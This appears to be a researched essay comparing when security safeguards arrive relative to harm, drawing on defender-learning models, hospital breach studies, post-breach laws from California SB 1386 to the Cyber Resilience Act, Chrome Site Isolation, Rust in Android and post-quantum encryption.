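
Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the defender reacts. When β is small, the defender responds mainly to the latest attack, and when β is close to 1, it adjusts slowly.

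Suppose β stays at one half and both weights start at 1. The first intruder finds no defences and goes all the way to the database. The database edge's weight doubles to 2, while the web server's rises by 8%, so the database gets 65% of the budget. The web server is now the better target. Each attack on it raises its weight by another 8%, and after eight of these attacks both weights are 2 and the budget is split evenly.

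Barth and colleagues proved that this kind of learning works in general if β moves gradually towards 1. Let B be the budget, E the number of edges, T the number of attacks and m the average of 1/attack surface. Compared with the best fixed defence, the attacker's extra profit per attack is at most

B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + m) / T

For the two-edge data centre with the numbers above, this limit is about 31% of the budget after 10 attacks, 7% after 100 and 2% after 1,000. The best fixed defence is a demanding comparison because it is what a defender would choose if they knew the whole system and all the rewards in advance.

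Their guarantee about the attacker's return takes much longer to apply. In the same example, it takes more than half a million attacks to guarantee that the return is within 10% of what the best fixed defence would allow. The proof covers the worst possible sequence of attacks, so real defenders may learn much faster. Even so, few vendors would tell customers to expect even a hundred break-ins while the defence improves.

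A defender who learns from attacks can also do better than one who plans ahead from a bad forecast. If a system has ten identical entrances and only one leads to anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one it is will spread the budget evenly. The attacker then gets ten times the return it would have gotten if the planner had known. Barth and colleagues give the example of a vendor that finds five equally severe flaws in its product. A planner would divide its effort equally among them, while a learner would concentrate on the one attackers use.

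### When learning from attacks fails an AI vendor

Barth and colleagues' result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender has to survive several to learn anything. The defender must also be able to move its budget from one weakness to another without a penalty. They had in mind thefts of credit card numbers, which a business can survive, and security staff whom a manager can reassign.

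In their model, an attack is catastrophic only if the defender does not survive it. Snowflake survived the thefts of 2024, so by this standard they were not catastrophic. But an attack that a vendor hardly notices may bankrupt one of its customers, and a patient's medical records cannot be made private again once they are published. The vendor can learn from such an attack and protect later customers better, but that does not undo the harm to the first victims.

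Whether waiting makes sense for an AI agent depends largely on what the agent can do. If it only drafts text for a person to check, its vendor can reasonably wait to discover many flaws through use. If it can send payments or publish files, one failure may cause irreversible damage. A sensible vendor could wait for evidence about the first kind of agent and build safeguards in advance for the second. The case for waiting also fails when thousands of customers share the same vulnerable setting, because one method of attack works against all of them.

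The model also lets the defender respond after every attack, but real defenders may not detect an attack in time to do so. Snowflake said it became aware of the thieves more than five weeks after their first known activity. What it learned after that came too late to protect customers whose data was stolen in those weeks.

How freely a vendor can move its budget depends on what it sells. A cloud host can put engineers on a new problem within days and change the software on its own servers, but a chip designer can't rewire chips that customers have already installed. The maintainers of a connection protocol can publish a safer version, but every firm that uses the protocol then has to adopt it. Even a vendor that controls its servers may have to wait for its customers. Snowflake set a date for compulsory MFA more than two years after the thefts because customers' programs depended on passwords.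 Microsoft had to stop work on new Windows features to redirect its developers.

Böhme and Moore found that when defences require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start. Costs that make it hard to change course after an attack are therefore a reason to act sooner, as Collingridge would have expected.

Learning from attacks also requires noticing them. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that build their ability to respond only after incidents become frequent, severe or expensive. Besides the delay, managers became trapped in ignorance of the risks, because those who detect few incidents see little reason to invest, and without investment they continue to detect few. A vendor that plans to wait for evidence of harm therefore has to build monitoring before the harm occurs. For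 an agent platform, that might mean recording which tools each agent used and what data it sent.

### Early and late spending in hospitals

Hospitals have provided one of the few tests of these ideas. M. Eric Johnson described two camps in Owen Graduate School of Management's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* One wanted hospitals to observe attacks before spending money, to avoid wasting it on "phantom dangers". The other thought hospitals learn their own weaknesses by trying to prevent attacks.

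*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security investments made before a security failure (proactive) with those made afterwards (reactive) in 2,386 US healthcare organisations. The data covered 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Kwon and Johnson used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate how the risk of a security failure changed over time.

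Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures. In one version of the analysis, which measured investment in money, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. For reactive spending, the difference was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from chance. Kwon and Johnson also concluded that proactive investment was more cost-effective.

A serious difficulty with the comparison is that reactive investments, by definition, follow a failure, so the reactive group consists of organisations already shown to be vulnerable. Those that spent early may also have had better managers or more skilled staff. In one of Kwon and Johnson's models, proactive investors had a failure rate 94% lower where no law applied. A gap that large suggests that the groups differed in more than when they invested. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for this kind of self-selection,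 and the correction was significant in that model, a sign that selection mattered. But such corrections rest on assumptions about why organisations invested early, which the data cannot fully test.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) reached a less encouraging result. The study followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many security technologies each one used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Hospitals with more technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

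Angst and colleagues' explanation is that some hospitals adopt security mainly for show. Their statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups according to how their breach risk changed over the years. In the group they called "symbolic" adopters, having more security technologies was associated with a breach risk that rose over time. In the "substantive" group, the risk levelled off after about a year. Older, smaller and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group. But the researchers did not observe how seriously any hospital used its tools. The model formed the groups from the breach records themselves, so a difference in breach risk between them was to be expected.

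Hospitals might have bought more technology because they had suffered breaches. Angst and colleagues checked this by comparing technology in one year with breaches in later years, and vice versa, and the results barely changed. The link between technology and breaches could still arise because hospitals with more valuable records buy more protection and also attract more thieves, or because hospitals with better monitoring discover breaches that others miss. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten, so better monitoring could greatly increase the number discovered.

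The two studies also counted breaches differently. Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one breach between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515 for the same years in the same databases. When a group of hospitals under common ownership had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the group. They reasoned that most hospitals shared a patient index with the rest of their group, and they criticised Kwon and Johnson for not counting this way. But this method can count one incident dozens of times. Their annual total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, which may reflect a few breaches at very large groups. If large groups also owned more security technology, the counting method could have produced part of the association.

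Kwon and Johnson studied when hospitals invested, while Angst and colleagues mainly studied how much security technology they had, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. A hospital that bought one useful tool early would have less technology than one that bought ten useless tools late. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed firms in other industries for eight years and found that technology investment and breaches influenced each other, which makes cause and effect hard to isolate. Security measures did not reliably prevent breaches unless firms also gave more attention to the threats.

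An AI infrastructure vendor could run a much better test than hospitals could, by turning on a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its customers a few months before the rest. The hospital studies may also understate what early action by a vendor could achieve, because hospitals chose protection mainly for themselves, while a vendor chooses for everyone on its platform. The evidence seems to have changed practice very little. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Struggling to Shift from Reactive to Proactive Cybersecurity* reports that healthcare organisations were still mostly reactive in a 2025 benchmarking study.

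Kwon and Johnson also found that where a law put pressure on organisations, each unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate only about 1% lower, instead of 4%. Temple University suggests that organisations under a mandate may focus on satisfying the rule instead of studying their own threats. Another possibility is that the law had already made them buy the most useful protections, so further spending added less. The data don't support one explanation over the other, but they do show that organisations under legal pressure had fewer failures to begin with.

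## Laws passed after breaches, 2002 to 2026

Legislators can require a safeguard from every company at once, which no customer can do. They usually act after a harm has become public, then take time to pass a law and give companies more time to comply. Some companies prepare early, but nobody can count on the protection until the law's duties take effect.

### Breach notices, from California to every state

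On 5 April 2002, intruders broke into California's payroll database, which held personal and financial information on the state's 265,000 employees, according to FindLaw's *Disclosure Of Security Breaches Required By New California Privacy Legislation*. The state discovered the break-in a month later, then waited more than two weeks before telling the employees, as Savin (2003) noted in *Report security breaches*. During that time, the employees had no reason to check their bank accounts for fraud.

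California's governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1386* on 25 September 2002. From 1 July 2003, the law required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorised person had probably acquired their unencrypted personal data. No other state had such a law at the time, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1035* (2019).

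The bill predates the break-in, although FindLaw describes the law as a response to it. Plural Policy's *SB 1386* shows that a senator introduced the bill on 12 February 2002 and that the Senate passed it on 11 April, before the state had discovered the intruders. The bill may not have included the notification duty at that stage, since the Assembly amended it as late as 23 August.

Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the measure, later listed causes that included "a spelling error, an afterthought" and the personal experiences of 120 state legislators. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes the list. California has 120 legislators, and the law firm Littler reported that the payroll database included legislators' records. The Assembly approved the bill by 78 votes to 0. The break-in may well explain why nobody voted against the bill,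 though it probably didn't inspire it.

The law was in force by the next large case. In autumn 2004, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records to other businesses, found that criminals had opened accounts by posing as legitimate customers. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. After officials in other states objected that their residents had received no letters, ChoicePoint extended the notices nationwide, eventually reaching 163,000 people.

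Other states then copied California. Romanosky and colleagues counted eight more notification laws that took effect in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and found that 45 states had one by the end of 2009. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports that the last states followed in 2018.

### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

Mirai was a program that searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and tried to log in to them with about 60 factory-set username and password combinations. Many owners had never changed these logins, and some devices gave them no easy way to do so. Mirai combined the captured devices into a botnet, a group of machines under one operator's control, and used them to flood websites with traffic. On 20 September 2016 it attacked the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs. A month later it attacked Dyn, a company that directs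 internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day.

The makers of these devices had plenty of warning before Mirai appeared in 2016. In 2012 an anonymous researcher mapped the internet by taking over about 420,000 devices that had default passwords or none. Criminals had also built smaller botnets in the same way before Mirai. Lags counted from Mirai are therefore too short if the harm is defined as any attack through a factory password.

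California again legislated first. Its connected-device law, SB 327, passed in September 2018 and took effect on 1 January 2020. The law required manufacturers to give each device "reasonable" security. If people could log in to a device from outside its local network, its maker could meet this duty by giving every unit a different password or making the owner choose a new one before first use. This password provision addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited, but Mirai was only one motive for the bill. Supporters also worried about connected toys that recorded children.

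Britain published a voluntary code of practice for connected consumer products in October 2018 and made part of it compulsory in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers selling there have had to avoid shared default passwords, provide a contact for people who find security flaws, and state how long they will supply updates.

The European Union first tried to regulate wireless devices through its existing rules on radio equipment. It adopted security requirements in 2021, then postponed them to 1 August 2025 to give manufacturers more time to adopt common standards, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices*. CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026) reports that the Cyber Resilience Act will replace those requirements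 on 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all connected hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any actively exploited flaw in their products. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. From then on, manufacturers must design products securely, ship them with secure default settings and repair flaws throughout a stated support period. An agent program that customers install on their own computers would normally fall under the Act, while a service that runs only on a vendor's servers mostly would not.

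The Act is only loosely connected to Mirai. The examples in the Commission's 2022 proposal included WannaCry, a worm that spread through Windows computers in 2017, and the 2021 attack through Kaseya's management software. The reporting duty began 62 months after the Kaseya attack, compared with 120 months after Mirai.

### SolarWinds and the supplier's signature

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks, to companies and governments. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to the program. SolarWinds began distributing the altered program as a routine update on 26 March 2020. About 18,000 customers received it, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation on 13 December 2020,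 after finding intruders in its own network.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but can't regulate software companies in general, so this one worked through purchasing. Agencies were to use software only from suppliers who declared they followed secure development practices, such as keeping the systems that build software separate and requiring multi-factor authentication to reach them. The practices came from guidance that NIST, the US standards institute, first published in April 2020, a month after the first tampered update and eight months before anyone outside the operation knew about it.

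Turning the order into a working requirement took three years. The White House budget office told agencies in September 2022 to collect the declarations, and the cybersecurity agency CISA finished the form in March 2024. The deadlines were 8 June 2024 for critical software and 8 September for the rest. Suppliers completed the form themselves, usually without an outside check. A company with an undetected intruder in its build system could have signed it in good faith.

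The requirement then lasted less than 20 months. Vought (2026), the director of the budget office, withdrew it on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and called the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may continue to use the form and may write contracts that let them request a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

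The administration had already dropped a plan to write the declarations into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about how the change would affect suppliers. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says the requirement had caused some uncertainty. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty without it, because each agency can now ask for something different.

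The table counts months from the start of each harm to the law's enactment and to the day its duty applied.

| Harm and starting date | Law or rule | Enacted | Duty in effect | Months to enactment | Months to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California payroll break-in, 5 April 2002 | SB 1386 | 25 September 2002 | 1 July 2003 | 6 | 15 |
| ChoicePoint fraud, known by October 2004 | Notification laws in the next eight states | 2005 | 2005 | under 15 | under 15 |
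| ChoicePoint fraud | Notification laws in the last states | 2018 | 2018 | over 158 | over 158 |
| Mirai, 20 September 2016 | California SB 327 | 28 September 2018 | 1 January 2020 | 24 | 39 |
| Mirai | UK product security regime | 6 December 2022 | 29 April 2024 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirai | EU rules for wireless devices | 29 October 2021 | 1 August 2025 | 61 | 106 |
| Mirai | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 23 October 2024 | 11 September 2026 | 97 | 120 |
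| Mirai | Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 23 October 2024 | 11 December 2027 (scheduled) | 97 | 135 |
| SolarWinds, 26 March 2020 | Executive Order 14028, declarations for critical software | 12 May 2021 | 8 June 2024 (withdrawn 23 January 2026) | 14 | 50 |

All the lags are positive, and several are much longer than the 28 to 31 months Snowflake gave itself to make multi-factor authentication compulsory. The SolarWinds figures include almost nine months in which the government didn't know about the harm. Biden signed the order only five months after FireEye's announcement, and most of the delay came after he signed it.

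### Whether notification laws reduced identity theft

A notification law could reduce harm in two ways. People who learn that their data has leaked can block their cards, or freeze their credit records so that a thief cannot open accounts in their names. Companies may also protect data better to avoid the expense and embarrassment of notifying people about a breach.

Counting breaches before and after a disclosure law is a poor test of the law, because companies must now reveal breaches they could previously keep quiet. Romanosky and colleagues instead counted identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. They grouped the complaints by state and half-year, which gave 800 observations.

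States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere over the same months. Suppose complaints rise by 10% in a state without a law and by 4% in a state that has just passed one. The estimated effect is a reduction of about 6 percentage points, provided the two states would otherwise have moved together. Their statistical model makes many such comparisons at once:

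log(complaints) = effect of the law + other influences + the state's usual level + the national level in that half-year + error

The other influences included income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit records.

The published paper puts the average reduction at 6.1%. A draft of the same study gives 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and values the reduction at about $87 million a year. After a law was adopted, complaints were about 9% lower in more urban states than in less urban ones. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The effect was clear a year after adoption but not at six or eighteen months. The researchers suggested that people might take more care for a while and then start to ignore the letters.

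The estimate is fragile. In 2008 the same three researchers, using fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect (summarized by the blogger micheladrien, 2008). In the later draft, the effect on complaints per 100,000 people was 4.1% and only marginally significant. Victims report only some identity theft, and a new law may lead more of them to complain. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and the result held.

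The abstract describes a 6.1% cut in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the model uses all identity theft complaints, because the FTC data do not separate them by cause. According to the abstract, breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known. If that share holds for all complaints and the laws affected only thefts that began with a breach, those thefts must have fallen by at least 17% to lower the total by 6.1%. That is a large effect for a notification letter, given that fewer than a tenth of the people in the ChoicePoint case accepted free credit monitoring and 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored their letters.

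Later research is mixed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* covers the laws of all 50 states and finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But the study counts reported breaches, so better reporting could hide a real decrease.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared identity theft complaints since 2000 in each state that adopted a law with those in a weighted blend of other states. A basic duty to notify consumers had only a small effect, according to the abstract on Public Citizen's blog. Complaints were about 10% lower where companies also had to inform a regulator, and about 4% higher where the law made no exception for low-risk breaches. The increase may be because people who receive many trivial notices stop reading them, or because more notices prompt more complaints.

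Kesari's result may explain why stricter laws seemed no better in the earlier study. Romanosky and colleagues called a law strict if it had a low threshold for giving notice, covered all kinds of organisation and let victims sue. Their definition did not include a requirement to notify a regulator. A regulator can investigate a company and compare it with others, which few people who receive a breach notice will do.

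The idea that customers punish careless companies has less support. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain, which lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They used one bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 stores for the 20 weeks around the breach announcement. Of these stores, 188 were within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, so their customers could easily switch. If customers were angry enough to leave, sales should have fallen more at these stores than at the other 114, but the researchers found no difference.

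The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%. The number of visits is a better guide because its margin of error rules out a fall of much more than 5%. The comparison would also miss customers who stopped using both groups of stores equally. Home Depot's customers could switch by driving a few minutes further, whereas a company that has built its operations on one cloud or agent platform may need months to leave. Publicity alone would probably threaten such a vendor even less.

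### Patches after publicity

Publicity about a specific flaw may work better, because the vendor knows what to repair. In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compared how quickly software vendors patched flaws that were public and flaws that only the vendor knew about. At any given moment, an unpatched flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched if it was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

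The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software research, plotted the raw data on how long the flaws in the study, from 2001 to 2003, remained without a patch, and the curves seem to contradict the belief that publicity speeds repair. The two results can both be right. If researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first, privately reported flaws will get patches sooner on average even though publicity speeds up each repair. Arora and his colleagues adjusted for severity, so their estimate is more informative, but it depends on how well they measured severity and describes vendors of more than 20 years ago.

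Publishing a flaw before a patch exists also alerts intruders, so the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report to governments first. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer reports to a national response team, which normally shares the information with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when a team may delay sharing on security grounds.

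Before the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) required vendors to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, disclosure depended mainly on voluntary sharing, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had the system running within days of the deadline. The system has run for only three months, too short a time to show whether patches now arrive sooner. Because the duty starts only when someone is already exploiting a flaw, at best it protects people who would be attacked after the first victim.

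### Late for the first victims, early for the next

California's notification law took effect 15 months after the payroll break-in, too late to help the state employees whose records were in the database. But it had been in force for about 15 months when ChoicePoint discovered its fraud, and without it the people affected might never have received a letter. Whether the law counts as late therefore depends on which breach the lag is measured from. The password laws can be defended in the same way. Someone who buys a new camera in London is safe from Mirai's original method, even though the UK law came more than seven years after the attack on Krebs.

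This defence works only if the next harm resembles the last one. The largest botnet attacks of 2025 came from Aisuru, which was also made up largely of routers and cameras. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, measured one at 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs. Aisuru's operators took over devices mainly through flaws in the devices' software, and in one case through a manufacturer's update server, so unique passwords would not have stopped them. The laws also left millions of older devices in people's homes unchanged.

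Vought made a similar complaint about the declarations that followed SolarWinds, which covered software but "neglected to account for threats posed by insecure hardware". The criticism is fair, but his replacement policy doesn't require any particular check on hardware either. It refers agencies to a guide on listing hardware components and lets them decide whether to use it. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move from a single approach to requirements that each agency designs for itself. Agencies with skilled staff may well get better protection this way, but those without them may ask for nothing.

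Detailed rules can also distract companies from their own weaknesses, as may have happened to the healthcare organisations under legal pressure in Kwon and Johnson's study. A broader law avoids some of this problem but seems to take longer. California's law, whose only specific requirement concerned passwords, took effect 39 months after Mirai. Britain's three requirements took effect after 91 months, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which apply to almost every connected product, will take effect after 135. Breadth is only part of the explanation, because the EU also has to reach agreement among 27 countries.

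In 2008, American researchers showed in a laboratory that they could use radio signals to reprogram an implanted heart defibrillator and make it deliver a shock. In 2017, about 465,000 pacemakers needed a software update to fix a similar weakness. In December 2022, the US Congress required makers of connected medical devices to give regulators a plan for finding and repairing flaws and a list of each device's software components. WannaCry's disruption of hospitals in 2017 probably helped the law to pass. The requirement took effect on 29 March 2023, after researchers had demonstrated an attack on an implant but before any patient was publicly known to have been harmed by one.

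In an older case, HIPAA, Congress ordered security standards for electronic health records in 1996 without a particular breach to prompt it. Congress wanted hospitals and insurers to exchange claims by computer and expected risks to follow. Governments have also set deadlines for replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break. In each of these cases, experts could describe the danger in detail well in advance. Even so, the medical device law took more than 14 years from the laboratory demonstration, and it covers only devices whose makers applied for approval after it took effect, so patients with older implants still depend on the security the manufacturer chose to build.

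## Safeguards built before the harm: browsers, phones and encryption

Some vendors build a safeguard years before anyone requires it. Google separated websites from one another in its Chrome browser and moved its Android phone system towards a safer programming language. Cryptographers and technology companies designed new encryption to withstand quantum computers that nobody has yet built. These are among the strongest cases for acting on a forecast, although the forecasts were often wrong about which attack would come.

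### A separate process for each website

A web page often contains material from several sites, such as an advertisement from one and a video from another, each in its own frame. The browser has to stop code in one frame from reading another site's data, such as a bank balance. Chrome had drawn pages in separate "renderer" processes since 2008, and the operating system keeps the memory of different processes apart. But sites on the same page usually shared a renderer, so only checks in the browser's software stopped them from reading each other's data.

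Site Isolation gives each website its own renderer process, so a page with frames from four other sites needs five processes instead of one. A more privileged part of Chrome starts these processes, passes permitted messages between them and assembles the finished page.

Separate processes were not enough, because any page may load images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request a bank's data file as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the data would already be in the page's memory. Chrome therefore withholds files from other sites if they contain web pages or structured data. Many sites label their files wrongly, so Chrome also checks how a file begins. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) found that relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, compared with less than 1% when Chrome also checked the contents.

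The three engineers describe a five-year effort in which about 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Google turned the feature on for nearly all desktop users in mid-2018, so work probably began around 2013. The engineers expected attackers to exploit programming errors in the renderer. They counted 94 errors reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's contents.

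On 3 January 2018, researchers at Google and several universities disclosed a family of processor flaws called Spectre. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by timing its own memory reads, and use them to work out data it isn't allowed to access. A script on a web page could read other data in its process this way, even if the browser had no programming errors.

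Companies could already switch on Site Isolation in Chrome 63, released in December 2017. Google announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome*, published on 11 July 2018, that it was on for 99% of desktop users. In the meantime Chrome relied on stopgaps. Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, records that from 5 January 2018 Chrome disabled a feature that scripts could use as a precise clock. Reis and colleagues later judged this approach ineffective, because attackers have many other ways to measure time. Another stopgap changed how browsers ran scripts and slowed some programs by up to 15%.

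Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started its own version only in April 2018. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla was still rolling it out in May 2021, 40 months after Spectre became public, while Google had needed six months. Google has far more engineers than Mozilla, but Google's head start of about five years is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

Google also knew about the flaws before its competitors. Its researchers had reported them to chip makers in June 2017, seven months before the public learned of them. The company described its work on Site Isolation as independent of Spectre, and the project was well under way by then, but this early knowledge could have sped up the last few months of work.

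### What Site Isolation cost and what it prevented

The obvious drawback was higher memory use. Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome users over two weeks in October 2018. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each one used less memory, so total use rose by only 9–13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing. Returning to an earlier page slowed more, from 177 to 227 milliseconds in the faster cases. When pages were tested individually, memory use rose by as much as 89%, for a page that needed ten processes.

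The Chrome team accepted Site Isolation's extra memory use because Spectre was serious and the alternatives were poor. Without Spectre, the team might have kept the feature optional for longer. Phones have less memory to spare, and according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 77 on Android applied Site Isolation by default only to sites where users log in.

Site Isolation helped against Spectre before it fully covered the attack that had motivated it, in which an attacker takes over a renderer and sends false requests to the rest of the browser. In July 2018 Google was still writing the checks needed to contain such an attacker. Reis and colleagues evaluated those checks a year later, in Chrome 76. They also reported that Chrome received two reports of bugs that could let one site read another's data in the six months after the launch, down from nine in the six months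 before. Site Isolation blocked both of the later bugs. The drop is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other kinds of bugs.

Nobody has publicly identified a victim of a Spectre attack through a browser. If the first one appears after 5 December 2026, the desktop default will have preceded it by more than 100 months. The lack of known victims does not alone prove that Site Isolation prevented any thefts, because prevented thefts leave no record. Firefox users went without the feature for more than three years, and no victims are known there either, though the comparison is rough. Attackers may have had easier methods. Site Isolation was early and well designed, but its benefit against Spectre is still mostly reduced risk.

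### Safer code in Android

Much of Android's lower-level software is written in C and C++, which require programmers to manage memory. A small mistake in doing so can let an intruder read or overwrite data. Code Red exploited one such mistake, a buffer overrun in Microsoft's web server. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, catches most of these mistakes before a program can run. Google announced support for Rust in Android's system code in April 2021 and included it in Android 12 that October.

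Google used Rust and other memory-safe languages mainly for new code, where most flaws appear, rather than rewriting all the old code. Engineers find and fix errors as code ages, and Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The total number of memory flaws therefore falls once new code stops adding them, even if most of the old code remains.

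| Year | Memory flaws as a share of Android's security flaws | Number of memory flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | under 50 |
| 2025 | under 20% | not given |

Google published the last of these shares in November 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, so the share declined not only because other flaws became more common. Google also improved its testing and added other protections during these years, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to Rust alone.

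Comparing flaw rates by programming language gives more direct evidence. Google had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. Its C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to search it, and Google was measuring its own project, but these reasons don't easily explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

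Google acted before customers asked. Few phone buyers know which language their phone's software uses, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) did not publish its advice to adopt memory-safe languages until November 2022. But Google acted long after the harm began. The Morris worm exploited a buffer overrun in November 1988, almost 33 years before Android 12. By August 2011, about 122 months before Android 12, malicious software called GingerMaster was using a memory flaw to take control of Android phones.

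Part of this delay was unavoidable. Older memory-safe languages, such as Java, which Android apps have used from the beginning, manage memory while a program runs, which makes them a poor fit for much low-level code. Rust had no stable version until May 2015. Google could have started a few years earlier than it did, but probably not in 2008, when the first Android phone went on sale.

### Encryption that resists quantum computers

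When a browser connects to a website, the two sides agree on a secret key, and the site proves its identity with a certificate. Both steps have long relied on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. No such machine exists, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built.

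The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, replacing the old encryption takes 10, and that encryption will fail in 25. Records sent in the last five years before the replacement is complete will then become readable too soon (20 + 10 − 25 = 5). If the encryption fails after 12 years instead, all records sent during the 10-year replacement will become readable too soon.

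Google tested a quantum-resistant method in Chrome in July 2016. That December, NIST invited cryptographers to propose new methods, and later accepted 69 entries for public review. It chose four in July 2022 and published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Two of these are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures such as those in certificates.

Several companies added quantum-resistant encryption before the standards were final. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and in 2022 switched on quantum-resistant key agreement for all the websites it serves, according to an April post by Cloudflare (2026). The messaging service Signal added quantum-resistant protection in September 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in March 2024. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in April 2024, four months before NIST finished the standards.

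Vendors usually combined the new method with an established one, so that an attacker would have to break both. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes the common combination of ML-KEM and an older method called X25519. This adds only about a kilobyte in each direction and protects against a mistake in the new mathematics.

Government deadlines came after this early work had begun. In 2022 the United States set a 2035 target for moving federal systems to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order in 2026 brought the deadline forward to 2030. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Google had set its own deadline of 2029.

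### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods.

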